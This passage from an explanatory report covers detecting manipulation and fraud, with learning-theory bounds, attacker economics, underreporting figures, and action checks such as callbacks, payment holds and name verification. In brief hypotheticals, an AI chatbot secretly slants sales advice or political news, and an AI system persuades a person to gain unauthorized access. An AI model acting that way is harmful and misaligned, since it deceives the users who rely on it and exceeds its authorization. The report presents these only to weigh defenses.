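*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the missing feedback matters. With a finite list of candidate rules, the number of mistakes still has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of messages, but with an infinite list it may not. If only one of infinitely many kinds of message is a scam, the filter can let everything in until the scam appears and then block that kind, making one mistake. If only one kind is honest, a filter that blocks everything could keep blocking the honest kind forever without finding out. It can find out only by letting some scams in. With full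 feedback the filter would need only one mistake here too, but without it the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of messages.

Detecting manipulation can be harder than apple tasting, because people may not notice that they were manipulated, as Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment showed. A defender may then get no feedback on blocked messages and misleading feedback on the ones let through, since a satisfied customer looks like evidence of honest advice.

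Late feedback is a problem too. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that a delay only adds to the defender's losses if messages arrive at random, but multiplies them if an attacker chooses the messages. Suppose the bank learns the truth about each message only after 99 more have arrived. An attacker can then send the same new message 100 times before the bank learns about the first, so the limit of ten mistakes becomes 1,000.

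### When senders change their messages to suit the rule

The halving algorithm assumes that each message would be the same whichever rule the bank used. Researchers in strategic classification drop this assumption. They study people who change what a defender sees in order to get a favourable decision, as loan applicants do when they open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, showed that halving can then fail completely. In a banking version of their example, a bank wants to see one of ten documents before it changes a builder's account details. It has ten candidate rules, each of which accepts a different document. An honest builder could get any of the ten and will bring whichever the bank asks for. But only one of the ten rules accepts any given document, so a majority vote rejects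 them all, and the bank mistakenly turns the builder away. The bank can't use this mistake to discard any rule, because under any single rule the builder would have brought the right document and been accepted. It will therefore make the same mistake with every honest builder.

Ahmadi and colleagues solved this by requiring much less than a majority. If people can switch to at most Δ other versions of themselves, the bank should accept whatever at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept. Here Δ is 10, so the threshold is one-twelfth and the bank accepts all ten documents. When a fraudster gets in with one of them, the bank discards the rule that accepts it. Each mistake now removes at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules, which gives a new limit:

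mistakes ≤ (Δ + 2) × ln (number of candidate rules)

With 1,024 rules and a Δ of 10, the bank makes at most 83 mistakes instead of at most 10. It learns by being slightly too trusting, so some fraudsters have to succeed before it finds the right rule.

Choosing rules at random can reduce mistakes over a short series of decisions, but over a long series random methods face the same kind of lower limit on mistakes as predictable ones (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026, *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*).

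All these limits apply to a defender who knows what changes people can make. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, studied defenders who don't. In the worst case, a defender with 1,024 rules makes 1,023 mistakes, no better than trying the rules one by one. An attacker would need something like a million rounds to force that many mistakes on a defender who chooses at random, so the worst case may take a long time to reach. The limit falls back to ten mistakes if the defender sees what each person looked like before the change and knows which changes are bigger than others. A bank hardly ever has that information about a scammer, since it doesn't see what he would have written without the filter. A novel tactic is by definition a change the defender hadn't planned for, so the harder case, where the defender doesn't know the possible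 changes, is the relevant one.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that keeping the rule secret can backfire when people guess the current rule from earlier ones. If people give each older rule 90% as much weight as the one after it, secrecy can multiply the defender's mistakes by ten. When the rule is public, people who can't satisfy it have no reason to change anything, so the defender sees them as they are. When they have to guess the rule, they may change and still not satisfy it, so the defender learns less from rejecting them.

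### How long does a new approach make money?

Counting mistakes leaves out the attacker's finances. Suppose a new approach costs c to develop and earns r a day until defenders block it after d days:

profit = r × d − c

The approach pays only if r × d is greater than c. In an invented example, c is £500 and r is £100. If defenders take ten days to block the approach, the criminal makes £500. If they take four days, he loses £100. They have to block it within five days to make it unprofitable.

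Suppose AI cuts the cost of developing an approach to £50. Defenders then have to block it within half a day. If AI also doubles what the approach earns, they have six hours. But AI can also make defenders faster, for example by sorting user reports, so cheaper attacks don't necessarily give attackers the advantage. A bank can test this on its own cases by recording when a criminal's account received its first payment and when the bank blocked the approach, then adding up what the criminal took in between. It would have to estimate c, the cost of developing the approach.

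Facebook's engineers reasoned in much the same way. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the software that protected the site in 2011, when it made 25 billion checks a day. The paper divides each contest with an attacker into four phases. In the first, the attack runs unnoticed. In the second, the company has detected the attack and is preparing a response. In the third, the response works but the attacker hasn't realised, and in the fourth, the attacker is developing a way around it. The engineers tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two, so that attacks would stop being profitable.

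They valued speed above accuracy. They considered a filter with 2% false alarms today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, better than one with 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They describe a phishing campaign that the system detected in its eighth hour. If the system had also blocked the campaign completely then, even the £50 approach in the example would have lost money.

Facebook's engineers also tried to make each new approach harder for attackers. When they filtered out phishing messages with predictable subject lines, the attackers only had to add punctuation and images, but once they began checking the internet addresses the messages came from, the attackers needed networks of hijacked computers. The engineers also hid some of their responses. A suspected phisher could still see his own messages on the site after they had been hidden from his targets, so he took longer to realise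 he had to change anything.

This concerns a different situation from the finding that secrecy backfires, although the two seem to conflict. Shao and colleagues count mistakes in judging a series of people who each want approval once. Their model doesn't include an attacker who wastes days sending messages that nobody receives.

The length of the contest can also determine which defense is better. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) simulated a defender who kept switching a computer between operating systems. Attackers needed about 25 rounds of work, on average, to find a way into each system, and three successful rounds in a row to gain anything. One defense rotated three very different systems in a fixed order, and the other picked at random from five. The fixed rotation worked better in short contests and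 worse in long ones. Attackers facing the fixed rotation learned to put a lot of effort into breaking the system that least resembled the others. This was only a simulation, but it is a reason to distrust short trials, because a defense can look excellent while attackers are still learning how to beat it.

The break-even model doesn't measure harm to victims. A criminal who loses £100 because the bank blocked him after four days has still taken £400 from his victims. The model also fits government-paid propagandists badly, because they can carry on whether or not any approach makes money.

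### How long before anyone notices?

The time until defenders block an approach has three parts:

d = time until someone notices + time until someone reports it + time until defenders act

AI can most easily shorten the last part, but it can't sort reports that nobody has made. Suppose the victims of a fake investment site find out after 60 days, when they try to withdraw their money. If the scammer takes £100 a day, the total is £6,000 by then, even if the bank acts within a minute of the first report.

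Many victims never report fraud. According to the Police Foundation, a British think tank, 4.1 million people in England and Wales were victims of fraud in 2024, and victims report less than a third of frauds to the police. Which?'s *Fraud falls 13% but remains most dominant crime* gives a lower share for the year to September 2023, when victims reported fewer than one in seven frauds to the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting service.

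In the United States, people aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reports that the agency estimates the true figure at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, a range so wide that the FTC has only a rough idea of how much is lost to unreported fraud.

In a survey cited by a UK government evidence review, victims' reasons for not reporting fraud included thinking that another authority would report it (15%) and thinking it was too trivial (5%). The review warns that the way the survey asked the question may have hidden more personal reasons, such as shame or fear of not being believed.

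These figures don't show how long the other victims waited before reporting, though reporting late can be as damaging as not reporting at all. The FBI has a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain for freezing stolen money before it disappears. In 2025 it froze $32.9 million of the $65.4 million at stake in cases involving older people, according to HousingWire. That is about half, but those cases covered less than 1% of the $7.7 billion that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing that year, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*.

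A low reporting rate does less harm when an attack is large, because somebody will soon report it. But if one recipient in 200 reports a scam text and the scammer sends it to only 20 people, the chance that any of them reports it is less than 10%. If an AI also writes a different story for each target, defenders have to learn something from the report that applies beyond that one story, or find something the scammer reuses, such as a bank account.

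Influence on beliefs is even harder to discover, because there is no missing money to trace. Even if a voter suspected that her assistant had spent a year leaving out one side's best arguments, investigators would struggle to separate its influence from that of the news and her friends. They also couldn't reverse that influence the way they can freeze and return stolen money.

But sometimes people other than the victim can notice an attack. Stein and colleagues found that people whose computers had become infected were often unaware of it. Facebook caught the malicious software mainly because the victims' friends marked the messages it sent as spam. The company also learned from people who never complained, by counting deleted posts and rejected friend requests. If a company let an auditor compare its chatbot's recommendations, he could likewise notice manipulation that customers missed.

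### What attackers can't see

Attackers often have poor feedback too, so a fair comparison has to include what both sides can find out:

| Type of manipulation | What the attacker learns | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Scam texts sent in bulk | Who paid, but not why the others didn't | Reports from victims and from people who saw through the scam |
| A tailored request, like the fake Dan's | Whether this person paid | Perhaps one report, about a story he may not reuse |
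| Political propaganda | Likes and shares, but rarely changed votes | What the posts say, but rarely whom they persuaded |
| A biased sales chatbot | Every reply and purchase | Little from customers, but a lot from the chatbot's records |

The bulk scammer's position is the weakest of these. When his text fails, he hears nothing back, but the phone company may receive a copy of the text, the number it came from and the link inside it. The FTC notes that older adults report losing money at a lower rate than younger adults, and suggests that one possible reason is that they are more inclined to report scams that didn't work. An attacker who experiments a lot therefore also gives defenders more data to learn from.

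An attacker could practise on simulated people first, as the persuader trained by Liu and colleagues did. His failed attempts would then leave no trace for defenders to find, but tactics that worked in simulation might not work on real people.

The company behind a biased chatbot is in the strongest position, because it sees every conversation and sale, and its customers have little reason to complain. The balance here depends more on who can read the records than on how fast anyone learns. An auditor would have to pose as a customer many times unless he had access to those records, which would give him as much information as the company.

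Some attackers need to succeed only once. A criminal robbing a company's payroll may need only one employee's password, and an AI system trying to gain unauthorized access may need to persuade only one person. If the attacker can keep trying, even a small chance of success per attempt becomes dangerous, and blocking an approach the day after it succeeds is too late.

Most of the manipulators in the table can't achieve much with one success. A bulk scammer needs many victims, a sales chatbot has to influence customers every day, and a propagandist usually has to shift thousands of votes and keep them shifted until the election. They have to keep using an approach that works, which gives defenders more chances to discover it. Defenders can also sometimes limit the damage from a single success. For example, a bank can sometimes freeze a transfer, and a company can cancel a stolen password. But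 if the payroll thief has already moved the money out of reach, what defenders learn from his attack can only help protect other companies.

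## Which defenses work without recognising the tactic?

Defenses that work without recognising the tactic guard an action, such as paying a new account, regardless of the story that led to it. A payroll thief needs only one success, so a company has to block the payment after he has persuaded an employee and before the money leaves. It can list the accounts it already pays and check any account not on the list, much as Ranum listed the programs on his computer.

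### A cloned voice on the phone

Suppose a criminal calls Priya, a finance clerk, using a clone of the voice of Helen, her chief executive. He says a deal will collapse unless Priya sends £28,000 to a new supplier within the hour. This sum is about the average loss in frauds where a criminal poses as a senior manager, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from British banks.

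Priya has learned that urgency is a warning sign, but Helen is often in a hurry, and Priya is completely convinced. Her company has two rules for payments to new accounts. The clerk must ring whoever requested the payment, using the number in the company directory. The payment software then releases the money only after a second employee has made a separate call and approved it. Priya rings Helen, who says she never asked for a payment. The check works however convincing the voice was, because Priya's call goes to Helen and not to the criminal.

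chance of loss = chance that the caller convinces the clerk × chance that the checks then fail

If the checks fail 2% of the time, a clumsy caller who convinces one clerk in ten succeeds 0.2% of the time, while a voice clone that convinces every clerk succeeds 2% of the time. A better voice can't raise that figure.

These checks work only if the caller can't influence them. If Priya may skip the call when Helen says she is too busy, a caller posing as Helen will say that. The software is the stronger safeguard because it stops Priya from sending the money alone even if she believes the caller.

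### Calling back and checking the name

Families can also verify a request for money through a phone number or app they already trust. Huffman (2026) recommends this in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, using the example of a fake call from a grandchild who needs money after a car accident.

British banks have automated a related check, Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The fake Dan would need an account in Dan's name or a good excuse for the mismatch. The largest banking groups introduced the service from 2020, and it covered around 90% of transfers on the two main payment systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

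Losses to invoice and mandate fraud, which includes scammers posing as a builder with new bank details, fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and the number of cases halved. This is consistent with name checks helping, but there was no comparison group without the checks, and losses among personal customers rose by about a quarter in 2025.

These checks confirm who will receive the money, but not whether that person is honest. UK Finance divides these frauds into two groups. In the first, a criminal redirects a payment meant for someone else. In the second, which includes fake investments and romances, the victim pays the person she meant to pay. Redirection caused more than half of the losses from victim-authorised transfers in 2020, but less than a quarter in 2025. Losses in the second group rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million, partly because victims had only just discovered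 some older frauds.

In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering returned to their bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them there and were waiting outside in a van. Phoning the company to check the request would have reached the same people. A bank employee called the police, who arrested the two people in the van on suspicion of fraud.

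### A second person who hasn't heard the story

The bank employee could judge the payment without having heard the roofers' sales pitch. Approval by a second person relies on the same advantage. If two approvers each have a 20% chance of believing a false request, and they judge it independently, both will believe it 4% of the time. If the second trusts the first, the figure stays close to 20%.

Criminals can also supply the second opinion themselves. In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The criminals would not have controlled a colleague reached through the company directory, just as the hijackers of United 93 did not control the people the passengers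 phoned.

The staff member who called the police about the roofers was following the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to spot signs of fraud and alert the police. UK Finance credits it with 12,034 emergency calls and £58.8 million of prevented losses in 2025. The scheme isn't fully independent of the scammer's tactics, because staff do look for red flags, but they look at the customer and the payment instead of the scammer's message. Its reach is small, since only about 1% of the fraudulent transfers that customers authorised that year went through a branch, compared with almost 80% through a banking app.

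### Holding a payment

Most British bank transfers arrive almost immediately, and scammers exploit this. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'Simply being aware is no longer sufficient protection'* that more than half of UK victims paid within 30 minutes. A delay gives victims time to think and other people time to reach them.

British law normally requires a payment to arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if, by that deadline, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If a customer sent money on a Monday, the bank would have until the end of Tuesday to establish grounds for suspicion and could hold the money until the end of Friday.

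The bank may use the extra time only to decide whether to make the payment, and must not delay longer than necessary, as FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains. It can contact the customer or someone else who may know about the payment, such as the real Dan. The minister who announced the draft rules said the time would help "break the fraudster's spell", according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*.

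These rules still depend on detection, because they let a bank hold a payment only if it suspects something. But the bank can detect an unusual payment without knowing what the scammer said. The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by Britain's financial regulator of 60 confirmed cases at six companies, describes a victim who tried to make five fairly small payments to the same new account in one day. The company handling the payments held the last two for a member of staff to review, which prevented further losses.

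Some companies also put temporary limits on the accounts of customers about whom they were seriously concerned. A daily limit caps the damage at

greatest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

If an account has a daily limit of £500 and nobody notices the scam for ten days, the victim can lose at most £5,000 from that account, whatever story the scammer tells.

### Did these controls reduce fraud?

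In October 2024, a new rule made British banks refund most people who had been tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that banks had added payment holds, closer monitoring, targeted warnings and specialist teams. In the rule's first year, the value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year.

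The five banks and payment companies that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. Since the worst performers faced the largest bills under the new rule, this suggests their efforts caused some of the fall, although unusually bad figures also tend to improve by chance.

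The 21% estimate doesn't measure the effect of holding payments. The delay law took effect in the same month as the refund rule, and Frontier Economics excluded both it and name checks from the evaluation. The estimate also covers only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this limit misses many romance and investment frauds, which can run for months or years before the victim realises.

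UK Finance's figures show losses rising 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Both this and the evaluation's result can be right. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes many older scams. It also includes business and international payments, which the evaluation excluded. The controls' effect on slow frauds will become clear only when more victims have come forward.

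### How do attackers adapt to the checks?

When a bank questions a payment, the scammer needs the victim to give a convincing answer. In 42% of the cases the FCA reviewed, victims misled their bank about what a payment was for, often under the scammer's influence. One victim sent £190,000 abroad in 15 payments, supposedly to buy property, and staff didn't ask for documents. Another victim produced documents that turned out to be fabricated. The FCA studied only frauds that had succeeded, so the 42% doesn't measure how often checks fail.

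Honest answers don't help if staff accept them too easily. One victim told staff a partner in the military could receive money only as cryptocurrency sent to Iraq. Staff had seen screenshots of the couple's conversations, but they approved the payment without questioning it. They intervened four times without recognising the fraud.

Scammers also split their requests into small steps. UK Finance reports that romance fraud victims made an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, the most for any type of transfer fraud. One victim in the FCA's review made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000. Those payments averaged about £179, so a check on only large payments might never have stopped one, but a running total would have grown by about £6,000 a month.

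A scammer can also weaken the bank's check by asking for a few small, harmless-looking payments before asking for more. Once the bank treats an account as trusted, it is less likely to question further payments to it.

Banks send a one-time passcode to a customer's phone to confirm a card payment, so a thief with only the card number can't complete it. Criminals now persuade people to tell them the code. UK Finance credits measures such as passcodes with reducing the average loss per case, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025 for purchases with stolen card details. But the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million, so total losses fell only from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. If AI makes each attempt cheaper, criminals will more easily make up for smaller thefts by committing more of them.

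Fraudsters' remaining option is to move to a channel with weaker checks. The refund rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, and Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses to fraud involving these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Nobody knows how much of that rise was due to displacement, but if all of it was, it would cancel more than half of the £73 million reduction. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from £59 million to £153 million, but they were already rising before the rule.

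Attackers can adapt quickly. One payment company told Frontier Economics that when a system changes, "the fraudsters are there within a couple of days". Scammers also tell some victims to open an account at another bank, which has no record of their usual payments. The first bank can't track the money after it reaches the new account.

### Friction and exceptions

Every check on an action also slows down honest people. Frontier Economics found that losses to transfer scams had fallen from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. Suppose that, at the lower rate, a bank delays 1% of the money and catches 80% of the fraud. For each £1 million sent, it delays £10,000, of which about £93 is fraudulent. It therefore delays about £107 of legitimate money for every £1 of fraud it catches.

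That ratio is less alarming than it would be for a warning about manipulative messages, because an honest customer can answer a question and get the payment released, whereas someone who wrongly distrusts good advice may never find out. But delays can do real damage when the money is for wages or a house purchase. Banks couldn't give the evaluators comparable figures for how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate, so how much the delays harm honest customers is unknown. Banks and payment companies spent an estimated extra £44–56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting.

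Small obstacles can also put people off. An online payment provider reported that the share of customers who completed a payment fell by about ten percentage points after a bank began requiring a card reader for first payments to a shop. Some of the lost payments may have been fraudulent, but most were presumably genuine, since they were payments to merchants.

This inconvenience creates pressure for exceptions. Priya's company might let her skip the call for regular suppliers, then for payments under £1,000, and then when the chief executive is travelling. Each exception may save time on hundreds of honest payments. But a criminal can choose which payments to imitate, so an exception that covers 1% of honest payments could cover all of his fraudulent ones. For example, someone with a clone of the chief executive's voice could exploit the exception for her travel.

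A company can limit this by recording every exception and giving each an expiry date. It can also make the check quicker, for example by ensuring a second approver is always available, so staff have less reason to avoid it.

### Undoing a purchase and slowing a chatbot

Some checks apply after a decision has been made. In the UK, people can generally cancel a contract they made online or by phone within 14 days, without giving a reason. If Margaret buys a heat pump this way on the advice of a chatbot secretly sponsored by the manufacturer, she doesn't have to prove that the chatbot manipulated her, or even know that it did, to cancel.

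The two-week cancellation period helps only if she has some reason to reconsider. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some of the AI's influence on political opinions remained after five to ten months, so two weeks may not be enough for the effect to fade on its own. The period is more useful if she talks to an independent engineer before it ends. It offers little protection against fraud, since a thief won't honour a cancellation, and the customers in the guttering case had no contract to cancel.

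A limit on the length or speed of a chatbot's messages would also work without identifying a tactic. In those experiments, holding AI to human debaters' length and speed removed its lead over them. But a dishonest operator would ignore the limit, and a chatbot that people use every day could spread the same claims over a month. The limit would also make the chatbot less useful to Margaret, because a full answer about heat pumps takes more than 54 words.

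### What if there is no action to hold?

A bank can hold a £2,400 payment for a few days because the money has to pass through it. Changing one's mind about a candidate has no similar checkpoint, because it doesn't need anyone's approval. Voting is a single action, but election officials can't fairly hold a ballot while they investigate why the voter chose that candidate. The secret ballot defends against bribery and threats without anyone having to recognise the tactic, because the person paying or threatening can't confirm how anyone voted. It doesn't protect voters from deception.

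Loyalty is even harder to protect, because it can grow through hundreds of conversations, none of which looks important. In romance fraud, a bank can block a payment without changing what the victim believes. Banks told the FCA that even a visit from the police doesn't always convince a victim. One company closed a victim's account after every other attempt to help had failed. That stopped payments from the account, but the victim still trusted the scammer and could try another bank.

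Checks can limit what someone does because of a belief. A charity could let new donors cancel large gifts within a month, and an AI assistant could need separate approval to spend its user's money. These measures would protect people's savings from a manipulative assistant, but they wouldn't correct false beliefs about a candidate or a war.

### Using both kinds of defense

Lists of tactics and checks on actions fail in different places:

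| Attempt | List of tactics | Check on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a fake bank fraud team | Helps, because the warning signs are obvious | Helps, if the customer rings the bank's own number |
| Fake Dan's new bank details | Helps little | Helps, through a call to Dan or a name check |
| Dishonest roofers at the door | May help, if they are pushy | Helps if someone independent reviews the payment |
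| Chatbot secretly paid to recommend a heat pump | Helps little | Helps if the buyer learns more before the right to cancel ends |
| Assistant that slants political news for a year | Helps little | Offers almost nothing to check |

A list of known tactics can stop a scam at the first message, before the victim becomes attached to the scammer or starts lying to her bank. Losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks this is probably because of advertising and warnings about how banks behave, though banks also improved their checks over that period. Lists also help banks decide which payments to hold, because staff need some grounds for suspicion.

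Checks on actions protect people who have missed every warning sign, and they keep working when a scammer invents a new story. But combining two defenses may help less than their separate results suggest. Suppose 500 people try to pay a scammer and a bank's checks stop 80% of them, so 100 lose money. If training cuts the number who try to pay to 400 and the checks still stop 80%, only 80 lose money. But the training may have mainly deterred doubtful people, whom the bank could easily have stopped. If the checks stop only 75% of the remaining, more convinced people, 100 still lose money. A bank would have to test the two defenses together to find out which happens.
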